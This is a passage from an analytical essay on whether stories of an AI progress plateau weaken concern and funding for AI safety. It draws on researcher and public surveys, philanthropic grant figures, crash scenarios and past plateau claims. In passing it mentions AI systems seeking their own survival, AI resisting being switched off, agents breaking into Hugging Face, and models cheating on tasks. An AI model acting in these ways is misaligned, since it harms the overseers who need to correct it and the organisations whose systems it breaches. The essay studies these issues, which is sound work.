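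Another of Field's questions comes closer to measuring belief in a plateau. Only 27% of the experts agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, while 73% disagreed or were neutral. By the same arithmetic, at least half of the whole sample were doubtful or neutral about current methods but still thought researchers should be concerned, so scepticism about those methods does not rule out concern about safety.

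Expecting slower progress may reduce concern about safety. Field found a strong correlation between agreeing that AGI is "too far away" to worry about and holding other sceptical beliefs. But that statement is a poor measure of timelines, because it combines a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a judgement about whether to worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 and worries about it anyway would have to disagree with it.

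Field's charts of "desired timelines" show when respondents thought people *should* build AGI, not when they expected it. Those who wanted it soon were much more likely to believe that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI than those who never wanted it. This is a link between optimism about control and wanting AGI soon, which people can want even if they expect it to take decades.

Field also ran an experiment, assigning each expert at random to one of four readings. One was part of *Situational Awareness*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that describes very fast progress in the near future, and another was an ordinary WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of the readings had a clear effect on the experts' beliefs, but this tells us very little because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. With about 22 readers per text, the formula above gives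 a detectable difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, so Field would probably have missed anything but a very large effect.

One expert objected in writing that the reading extrapolated from a trend and "assumes the underlying model doesn't have a plateau". For this expert at least, the possibility of a plateau was a reason to dismiss a warning.

Experts may also disagree because some know more about safety research than others. Experts were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated if they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing this research. But the correlation is weak ($r = -0.23$), and the scepticism could come first, since people who already think the risks are overstated have little reason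 to read about them.

### Do long timelines go with less worry?

In most surveys, people with long AI timelines worry less than people with short ones, which is consistent with the idea that expecting slow progress makes people complacent. The size of the difference depends heavily on who answers.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers conducted in June and July 2024, a few months before the first reports of diminishing returns. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable and a quarter disagreed. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment (making AI do what people want), compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who doubted that it was inevitable were more likely to name hype (10% compared with 2%).

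This fits the idea that belief in AI's potential goes with fear of it, but something "inevitable" could arrive in 2027 or in 2300. Respondents also gave only one worry, so their answers don't measure how much safety work they wanted. A researcher whose main worry is fraud may still want companies to test their models thoroughly.

People who doubted AGI worried 2% to 5% less about privacy, which does not fit very well with the idea that they simply redirect their concern to the problems of existing AI. Believers in AGI were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so stronger belief went with both more fear and more haste. The same combination appeared in Washington in 2026. Of all the answers, 1% expressed the opposite worry, that AI progress might stall.

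People who work on catastrophic risk show a similar pattern. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit in 2026. Half of them gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, defined as AI able to automate over 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025. The median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%.

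Leaders with longer timelines tended to give lower estimates of this risk, but the correlation was weak ($r = -0.25$), with timelines accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.48 and zero.

Their spending priorities differed more clearly. Leaders who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend), while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The whole group strongly favoured more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power (43 of the 59 wanted this). This looks like redirection and is some of the best evidence for it. But one reader commented below the survey that the question was ambiguous. Some leaders may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one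 danger means less for another, while others may have felt free to ask for more of everything.

The bigger problem is how respondents were selected. Another commenter argued that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become safety leaders. This probably hides part of the link between timelines and worry. Suppose two people expect AGI in 2060. One is relaxed about it and works in another field. The other is very worried for some other reason, such as distrust of AI companies, and joins a safety organisation. The survey includes only the worried one, so long timelines look more compatible with fear than they are in the wider population. Even the leaders with "longer" timelines expected AGI by 2045 at the latest, which would count as a short timeline in most other surveys.

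Comparisons between groups, by contrast, can make the link look too strong. Half of the volunteer forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, the forecast was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The volunteers' timelines were 17 years shorter, and they were about twice as likely to see that much risk. But Epoch AI notes that views like theirs are fairly common among people interested in AI safety, so many of the volunteers may have picked up their timelines and their fears together.

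### When researchers' forecasts moved

Grace and colleagues offer a better test, because AI Impacts, the research group behind their survey, asked AI researchers similar questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called high-level machine intelligence. It also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and researchers consistently gave much later dates, although the two questions sound nearly the same.

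| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every job | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 70% |

Support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Over the same period, researchers' forecast for when AI could do every task moved by one year, and their forecast for when it could do every job moved 28 years later. They also pushed back their forecasts for most of the individual tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016. In the following year, the forecasts for every task and every job moved earlier by 13 and 48 years respectively, while support rose by only 2 points.

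Sampling error does not explain this pattern. Only 167 people answered the safety question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, so the 19-point rise between those years has a margin of error of about 9 points, but it is still a real rise. The 2-point rise in 2023 has a margin of error of about 6 points, so support may not have changed that year.

The earlier rise in support for safety more likely happened because safety became a normal part of machine learning after 2016 than because researchers expected a shorter wait. The forecast date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but the years remaining fell from 45 to about 38, and researchers may respond more to the years remaining than to the date. However, the years remaining then fell from about 38 to 24 in little more than a year, and support barely moved.

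The question may also have hidden some change, because it asked how much society should prioritise safety research *relative to how much it does now*. If safety research was growing, a constant 70% means that researchers wanted more and more of it in absolute terms. The share also had less room to rise because most people already said "more".

Researchers also did not become more worried about catastrophe between 2022 and 2023, when they came to expect powerful AI much sooner. The share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the median estimate stayed at 5%.

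AI researchers don't all find slow progress reassuring either. In 2023 AI Impacts asked them what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster progress, and the rest chose the current speed. A plateau would disappoint the 39% who wanted faster progress. They might well worry little about AI after one, but only because they weren't very worried before it.

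O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for asking them to put probabilities on extinction. The criticism seems fair for the probabilities, because most AI researchers have no training in forecasting and their answers depend heavily on wording. In 2023, their answers for "every task" and "every job" were about 70 years apart. The criticism matters less for changes between surveys that used the same wording. A more serious limit is that each survey reached different people, so we can't tell whether the researchers whose timelines shortened were the ones who came to want more safety research. The latest survey that AI Impacts lists on its blog is also from 2023, before either of the recent plateau stories.

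Grace and colleagues also asked about a danger Stuart Russell had described, that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023 more than half of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The ten men at Villa Serbelloni reached a similar conclusion in 1972, though the 2023 respondents were answering during a boom.

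### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Local officials in the United States changed their minds about AI much faster than AI researchers did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares a 2022 survey with one from 2023, after ChatGPT launched. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share with a negative outlook on AI rose from 35% to 55%.

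Officials became more worried and wanted more rules after seeing impressive progress, but the pace of progress may not be the only reason. The result is therefore weak evidence that people who expect slower progress become complacent. ChatGPT also gave many officials their first chance to use such a system, and it led to a year of news about cheating students, invented facts and threatened jobs. According to the study, other events between the surveys may have contributed too. Support for regulation also differed by party, which a change in forecasts alone would not explain.

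By contrast, AI researchers' support for safety research stayed almost the same over roughly the same period, even though their forecasts came 13 years closer. Many researchers already had a view on the subject in 2022, while officials' views were mostly less developed. The As-If Machine experiments also found larger changes among people who initially knew less. If this is a general pattern, an official who became alarmed within a year of ChatGPT might calm down just as quickly after hearing a convincing story about an AI plateau. Two surveys cannot show whether the effect works in that direction.

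### The public after GPT-5

Americans showed little sign of relaxing about AI after GPT-5's disappointing launch. About eight weeks later, in the week around 1 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 adults. Its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) says that three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development.

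The same people did not expect superhuman AI soon. According to the detailed results from the Future of Life Institute (2025), they thought it was much further off than AI at the level of human experts, and few expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. So most of the public apparently expected fairly slow progress and still wanted heavy regulation. However, a campaign group chose the questions, and pollsters can get high support for "strong regulation" of almost anything that sounds dangerous. Still, other polls also found plenty of worry. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.6% of 2,519 Americans considered AI very or extremely risky for society in October 2025.

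A single poll cannot rule out complacency, but repeated surveys help a little. *Pulse 2024*, a survey of 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024, found more worry about AI than in 2023. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence* describes the next wave, in which people on average agreed that AI poses a significant danger (1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3) and slightly disagreed that developers should speed up to gain the benefits (−0.3). Agreement with speeding up had grown only very slightly.

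In that survey, people who agreed with one kind of concern about AI also tended to agree with the others. This is another reason to doubt that the public shifts its worry from future dangers to present ones. Many people seem to have a general feeling about AI that covers both, so a story that weakens one fear doesn't necessarily strengthen the other.

The public may also ignore most news about the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10. The second survey came after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good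 record of predicting events, moved from 7.50 to 7.89, and members of the public moved from 7.18 to 7.25. If a year with a famous disappointment and several startling advances barely changes what ordinary people expect from AI, stories about a plateau are unlikely to change their support for safety by changing their expectations.

### Advocates with a little more time

Garrison Lovely's interviews, published in December 2025, come closest to a study of how people who already cared about safety reacted to talk of a plateau. Most of the 20 researchers and advocates he interviewed said their timelines to dangerous AI had lengthened slightly over the previous year. He writes in Obsolete that they were relieved and remained deeply committed to their cause. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher.

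Their reasons depended little on a particular date. Stuart Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought that many people should be working on the problem even if AGI were possible only within the next 30 years. She added that experts are still far more alarmed than they once were, even though their forecasts have recently slipped by a year or two. They used to expect AGI to be many decades away, and most now expect it within a few years to 20 years.

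These people have built careers and reputations on the danger of AI, so they were the least likely to lose interest after one disappointing model. If they had lost interest, they had no obvious reason to admit it to a journalist while White House advisers were announcing that these people had been wrong. Their answers are good evidence that people can expect somewhat slower progress and still want strict rules, but poor evidence of how a legislator or a donor would react.

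Lovely also mentions researchers and advocates who work on "AI ethics". They tend to think that companies exaggerate the speed of progress, and many dismiss AGI as science fiction or a scam, but they too favour regulation because they worry about the harm that existing systems do. They would see a plateau as confirming what they had been saying all along. Lovely spoke to people who had stayed in their field. It is harder to find people who moved from one group to the other, or who stopped working on AI risk because they decided that progress had stalled.

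## Does money for safety research follow expectations of AI progress?

Charitable funding for AI safety kept growing in 2024 and 2025 despite reports that AI progress was slowing. It probably dipped in 2023, just after ChatGPT had raised expectations of AI, most likely because a cryptocurrency exchange whose owners had been major donors went bankrupt. Expectations do affect some funders. The largest one is giving far more in 2026 partly because it now expects powerful AI sooner. It is also counting on donations from people who have grown rich from AI, so a stock market crash could shrink safety grants even if donors stayed just as worried.

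### One funder, four figures for 2024

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Even this one funder's giving in a particular year is hard to determine. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, by its chief executive, Berger (2025), put its 2024 grants for technical safety research at roughly $50 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put the figure at $46 million, while McAleese, in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2025), counted $63.6 million in grant records. The figure in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) is $168 million, because it also covers security and "fieldbuilding", such as training new researchers.

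The table keeps the funder's own figures apart from totals for several funders.

| Year | Coefficient: technical research | Coefficient: research, security and fieldbuilding | Several funders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | about $80 million |
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million | $111 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million | about $540 million |
| 2026 (expected) | – | over $1 billion | about $1.8 billion |

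The first two totals in the last column are McAleese's estimates, and the other two are sums of the entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a public digest from 2026. The apparent fivefold jump between 2024 and 2025 is mostly due to this change of method. McAleese's 2024 total includes $63.6 million from Coefficient, while the bulletin's 2025 total includes $400 million. Coefficient's own wider series slightly more than doubled that year, which is probably a better guide to how much funding grew.

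The 2026 figures need more caution. The bulletin counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another, and its figure for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy is double the total for the first half of the year. Coefficient reports the money it has committed, some of it over several years, including $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Actual spending is therefore rising more slowly than the table suggests.

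Government spending is harder to break down by year. Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, but it is unclear how much of that it spent in any one year. The US National Science Foundation planned $10 million a year for safety research in 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the total.

McAleese estimated that the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller company, cost $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the number of staff by average pay, then doubled the result to cover overheads. He thought the estimate was probably too low, since large companies spend much more on computing than the non-profits used to set the overheads. The estimate is also several years old, so it doesn't show how companies reacted to either slowdown story.

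*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) cites very rough estimates of 20 full-time technical safety researchers at the end of 2016 and 300 in September 2022. By 2025 there were about 600, plus 500 people in policy and other non-technical work, according to the *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. One reader objected that this count omits academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. Still, funding can respond to changed expectations much faster than the supply of researchers can. The technical workforce apparently took three years to double, while Coefficient more than tripled its technical grants in one year.

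### Grants before and after four turning points

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. The collapse also eliminated several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding for the wider causes associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

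In July 2023, McAleese projected that the main funders linked to effective altruism would give AI safety about 30% less that year than in 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* also describes a fall as likely, but one that may have been smaller, because the projection seems to underestimate Open Philanthropy's funding. Demand for grants was high, and one new programme received about 600 applications. Funding for AI safety therefore probably fell in the first year after ChatGPT's release, even though interest in the field rose.

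Open Philanthropy still had money but too few grantmakers to distribute it. In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker who worked mainly on technical AI safety. In 2024 she decided to spend more time tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI was only a few years away. A search for a senior outside replacement failed, and a colleague took over late in the year. Expecting faster progress may therefore have slowed the grants for a while, because it left Cotra less time to make them.

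Four months after the November 2024 reports of diminishing returns, Berger wrote that the 2024 rate of spending on technical research had been "too slow". He blamed hiring difficulties and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. On the second point, he thought his organisation had not revised its views fast enough as AI progress changed the value of technical work.

This is some of the best evidence that low expectations can hold back safety money, though Berger described a funder that had underestimated how much researchers could now accomplish, not one that was complacent. Better models let researchers test for problems that people had only predicted, such as an AI resisting attempts to switch it off. If that is right, progress makes a safety grant both more useful and more urgent, and a real plateau would weaken both reasons for giving. The funder opened a call for proposals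 worth at least $40 million in early 2025 and had given $157 million by the end of the year.

Yearly totals can't rule out a funding pause of a few months after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, but other signs point against one. On 2 October, eight weeks after the launch, Open Philanthropy published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which encouraged other donors to join it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a safety research group, secured these commitments during 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences.

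In his 2026 letter, Berger wrote that there was "maybe a lull in mid-2025" in AI progress, and that he had begun each of the last few years expecting, "on some level", that progress would probably slow. He headed the largest safety funder, which tripled its technical grants even though he partly expected a slowdown. But some of his colleagues had much shorter timelines, and the organisation deliberately funded work suited to different possible futures, so a donor who decides alone might have acted differently.

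Mythos Preview, in April 2026, is the closest match between expectations of AI progress and funding. In March, Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff would be busy helping to create new organisations. By September, Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

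Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grants gave two reasons for the increase in the announcement. The first was shorter timelines, which she attributed to rapid progress, AI agents that write code, AI companies' revenue growth and her own daily use of AI, without singling out Mythos. The second was a possible wave of new donations, which organisations could use well only if they had already started hiring and planning.

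Growth in the money available probably explains a good part of the increase. Coefficient was also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare, and shorter AI timelines are not an obvious reason to spend more on farm animals. Still, it is hard to know how much each reason contributed.

Smaller funders do not all follow the same pattern. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, $13 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Its giving fell in 2024, when most people thought AI was advancing quickly, and recovered in 2025, the year GPT-5 was released.

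### How falling shares can cut grants

If investors come to believe that a plateau will reduce AI companies' earnings, the companies' shares fall, and foundations that own those shares have less to give. This can cut a safety budget without anyone deciding that safety matters less, whereas officials had to decide to cut British AI research after the Lighthill report.

Something similar happened in 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI. Open Philanthropy changed its plans midway through the year because a stock market decline had reduced its assets. It gave $350 million to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned. Its main donors still intended to give away virtually all their wealth. Its total grants were smaller than planned but rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022.

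A made-up foundation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose it has $20 billion, with 60% of it in AI and related technology shares, and gives away 5% a year. A plateau story then helps to start a crash in which those shares lose half their value and its other investments lose 20%. If it keeps giving away 5%, its grants shrink to this fraction of what they were:

$$1 - (0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2) = 0.62$$

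The foundation's grants would fall from $1 billion a year to $620 million, a cut of 38%. If it has already promised $400 million of each year's grants to existing projects, funding for new ones would fall from $600 million to $220 million, a cut of 63%.

The foundation could avoid cutting its giving by donating about 8% of its assets a year. Donors who plan to give everything away in their lifetimes can do that, and probably should if they think the plateau story is wrong. But the experience of 2022 suggests that foundations adjust their giving at least partly to the value of their assets.

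Share prices are a poor guide to AI progress, which makes this route more worrying. Nvidia's shares lost more than half their value in 2022 and reached their low about six weeks before ChatGPT launched. In January 2025, technology shares fell sharply because DeepSeek had made an impressive model cheaply, which is almost the opposite of a plateau. After GPT-5 disappointed users, Nvidia's shares stayed close to their record, so the best-known plateau story so far did not set off this chain of events.

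Much more money now depends on AI shares than in 2022. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so a crash before then would shrink what they could give. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, adds that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. He also reports that the foundation controlling OpenAI owns 26% of that company, a stake he values at about $130 billion.

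Most of this will probably not go to AI safety. Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, possibly including help with AI's effects on jobs. Charities that work on extreme poverty and wild animals are also hoping for donations. A boom in AI shares therefore doesn't guarantee more safety grants, though a crash would affect all these donors at once.

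Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example is Redwood Research, a non-profit funded by Coefficient that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim seems exaggerated for existing work, because Coefficient has funded safety research since 2015 with money that came largely from Facebook. It is more convincing for safety groups' planned growth. Epoch AI, for example, is roughly tripling its capacity with Coefficient's money, and its measurements are among the best evidence on whether AI has plateaued. If a false belief in a plateau crashed the market, it could eventually weaken one of the organisations best placed to correct that belief.

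Some donors might keep AI shares as a hedge. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and the donor has more to spend when the danger is greatest, while if it stalls, the donor has less money but also needs less. The hedge works only when share prices track the danger. If prices fall because of interest rates, a recession or a mistaken story, the donor loses money while the danger stays the same. Holding the shares also gives donors who fund scrutiny of AI companies a financial interest in those companies doing well, which could make them reluctant to support a slowdown.

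### Would a crash be good for safety?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether an AI crash would help them. Optimists argue that developers would have less money for chips and huge training runs, which would delay dangerous models and leave more time for safety work.

Whether the extra time makes up for the lost grants depends mainly on how long the grants stay low. Suppose powerful AI is five years away and safety work receives $1 billion a year. A crash then delays powerful AI by two years and cuts grants to $620 million a year. If grants never recover, safety work receives about $4.3 billion over the seven years, less than the $5 billion it would have received without the crash. If they recover after two years, it receives about $6.2 billion.

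Money is only a rough measure of how prepared people would be. New organisations need time to hire and learn however much money they have, so a delay could help more than these totals suggest. But some safety research requires studying advanced models, and a crash would delay those too.

A more pessimistic view is that the field would lose its credibility if the market crashed. People who had warned about powerful AI would look as though they had fallen for the same bubble as investors, and politicians would see less reason to act. This is plausible, because White House advisers treated GPT-5 as proof that the "doomers" were wrong even without a crash. The damage would probably be worst for advocates who had predicted powerful AI by a specific year. Those who argue, like Stuart Russell, that the case for concern does not depend on powerful AI being imminent would have less to retract.

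Others see a crash as the best opportunity to regulate AI. Companies would have less money for lobbying and less influence in government, while artists, environmental groups and workers who already dislike the industry would still want restrictions. Together, these groups might win stronger liability laws or limits on how companies collect data.

This is plausible for harms that people can already see. It is less plausible for rules about catastrophic risks, because a crash would make many people doubt that AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe is coming. Legislators also tend to fix whatever has just hurt people. After the dot-com crash and the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts. After an AI crash, better protection for investors would be a more natural response than mandatory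 tests for bioweapons knowledge. Politicians might even loosen safety rules to help a struggling industry.

The loss of money is the most predictable of these effects because it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Lost credibility and new laws depend on how people interpret the crash, and they might blame reckless companies as easily as alarmist researchers.

### Planning for AI within a few years

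Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety without expecting powerful AI soon. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. That was enough to justify grants, many of them for training people. One was a 2019 grant of $250,000 for a student side project that became MATS. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and is now one of the main training programmes for safety researchers.

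When the funder began to expect faster progress, it changed how it worked as well as how much it gave. In early 2025, Berger called it an open question whether the organisation should advise its main donors to spend significantly faster. That year, the organisation set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams still divide their work by subject and hedge across timelines.

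The funder also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In 2026, 12 days after first discussing the idea, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also committed $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Moving this quickly makes sense if there are only a few years left, but it leaves less time to notice a bad idea.

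Researchers have changed their publishing habits for similar reasons. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, describes how many of them avoid academic journals and conferences and instead post results online as soon as they have them. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." The article argues that posting online saves time but gives outsiders less chance to find mistakes.

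By contrast, no major funder seems to have announced since August 2025 that it was cutting AI safety grants, or moving to slower projects, because it now expected slower progress. The advocates who told Garrison Lovely that their timelines had lengthened were still working on the same problem. By March 2026 Coefficient's leaders were paying more attention to short timelines, so if the summer of 2025 had made any of them more relaxed, the effect did not last long.

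There were some cutbacks, but nothing ties them to belief in an AI plateau. Google DeepMind reduced some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model works by examining its internal parts. *Transformer* mentions this after describing criticism that the field had put too much effort into that approach, and does not connect it to slower AI progress. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individual researchers, now gives less than it used to, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that the fund is in transition.

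The lack of examples is only moderate evidence that no funder cut back because they expected slower AI progress. Funders tend to explain why they are giving more, but few explain publicly why they didn't renew a grant. These figures also would not include a rich person who was considering becoming a safety donor but dropped the idea after reading about GPT-5 in August 2025.

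## How often have claims of a plateau been right?

People have often been right that a particular AI method was nearing its limits, but claims that AI as a whole was stalling have a much worse record. The critics before the two AI winters were largely right about both, because researchers had nothing ready to replace the methods of the day. Since 2022, however, three well-known claims of a plateau were each followed by large advances. Forecasts of very fast progress have also been wrong, but for 2025 the best-known one was closer than a forecast of no progress would have been.

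### Five claims and what followed

AI companies usually release a new generation of models within 12 to 18 months, so the table below compares each claim with what happened over roughly that long afterwards. In March 2022 Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. In August 2025, soon after GPT-5's launch, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker whether AI was about as good as it would get for a while. He summarised his argument on his own site in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*

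| Claim | What it implied | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthill, 1973: general-purpose AI had achieved little | Faster computers would not rescue programs that rely on search | No breakthrough by 1975, and search-based methods stayed stuck |
| Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, 1984: enthusiasm for AI had got out of hand | The commercial boom would end in disappointment | The boom continued, then collapsed in 1987 |
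| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Bigger neural networks would not become reliable reasoners | ChatGPT after 8 months and GPT-4 after 12, both still prone to inventing facts |
| Press reports, November 2024: bigger models bring smaller gains | Pre-training no longer paid off as it had | Reasoning models took over, and time horizons grew from under an hour to about 12 hours |
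| Newport and others, August 2025: AI may not get much better for a while | Refining existing models would bring only modest, narrow gains | Time horizons at least quadrupled in six months, and AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis after 15 |

These are five of the most famous claims, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. The scoring rule can also count a warning as wrong because it came early. Minsky and Schank, two leading AI researchers, were right about the boom, but their 1984 warning would have been marked wrong after 18 months. Sceptics in 2025 could also be proved right later.

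Lighthill was right about programs that searched for solutions with little knowledge to guide them. Expert systems partly overcame this limitation by using stored human knowledge, but they too proved costly to maintain and handled unexpected cases badly. Neural networks, the basis of nearly all frontier models today, existed throughout both AI winters. Researchers popularised an efficient way to train them in 1986, but a neural network did not win a major image-recognition contest until 2012.

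In 2024 the wait for a replacement was much shorter. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September, two months before reports of problems with pre-training. When one method stalls, progress across the field depends largely on whether another is ready, and critics of the old method can't always tell if one is.

### What Marcus got right

Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, from December 2024, describes how Marcus listed tasks that successive models failed. GPT-2 was terrible at arithmetic, and GPT-3 proposed absurd solutions to everyday problems. When people gave GPT-4 his old prompts, it answered them all correctly. The blogger Scott Alexander had already described this cycle in 2022, in which a critic finds a task that the latest model fails, a bigger model does it, and the critic finds another.

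Marcus told Platformer that developers often train new models on the exact examples he publishes, so the models still miss slight variations. This is a fair objection to using his prompts as a test, but it cannot explain why companies such as Duolingo and Stripe built GPT-4 into their products. Obsolete describes GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, as useful for little more than a proof of concept.

Marcus was wrong that deep learning was near a wall, but he had a point about what it would need to become trustworthy. In the same 2022 essay, he argued that neural networks would need help from systems that follow explicit logical rules, and that claim has held up better. Much of the AI mathematics of 2026 comes with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which an ordinary rule-following program checks every step.

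### Newport's case

Newport's argument deserves more attention than most reactions to GPT-5 because he explained why progress should slow. GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved on their predecessors mainly because they were larger and pre-trained on more text. Some time after GPT-4, this approach began to bring smaller gains, so from late 2024 companies turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. On his account, post-training can raise test scores and improve products, but it cannot produce another leap like GPT-4.

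He was probably right about pre-training. OpenAI's co-founder and unnamed employees had told reporters much the same in November 2024. But GPT-5 is poor evidence of whether another hundredfold increase in pre-training compute would have worked. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Rohan Pandey, who worked on the model, as saying that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the model before, and that GPT-5 did not. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI would have tried such an increase if it had expected a large gain. But Sam Altman said the company had mainly aimed for a useful model that many people could afford, and GPT-5 was very cheap to use.

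The weak step in the argument is inferring a plateau in AI generally from a plateau in pre-training. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, made this inference on launch day when he said, "We are seeing the plateau: just scaling up is coming to an end." Progress from scaling up could end without AI reaching a plateau. The conclusion follows only if the gains from post-training are both small and narrow.

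The gains from post-training were large. Within 15 months, models went from school-level competition mathematics to famous open problems. Newport's claim that the gains would be narrow has held up better. Post-training works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and is harder to apply when success is hard to define or slow to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports on two tests of judgement by the non-profit METR. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

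### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizons are the most widely cited evidence against the plateau stories of 2024 and 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers collect self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score. They pay skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. Then they run a model six times on each task, check for cheating, and fit a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

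$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{k}}$$

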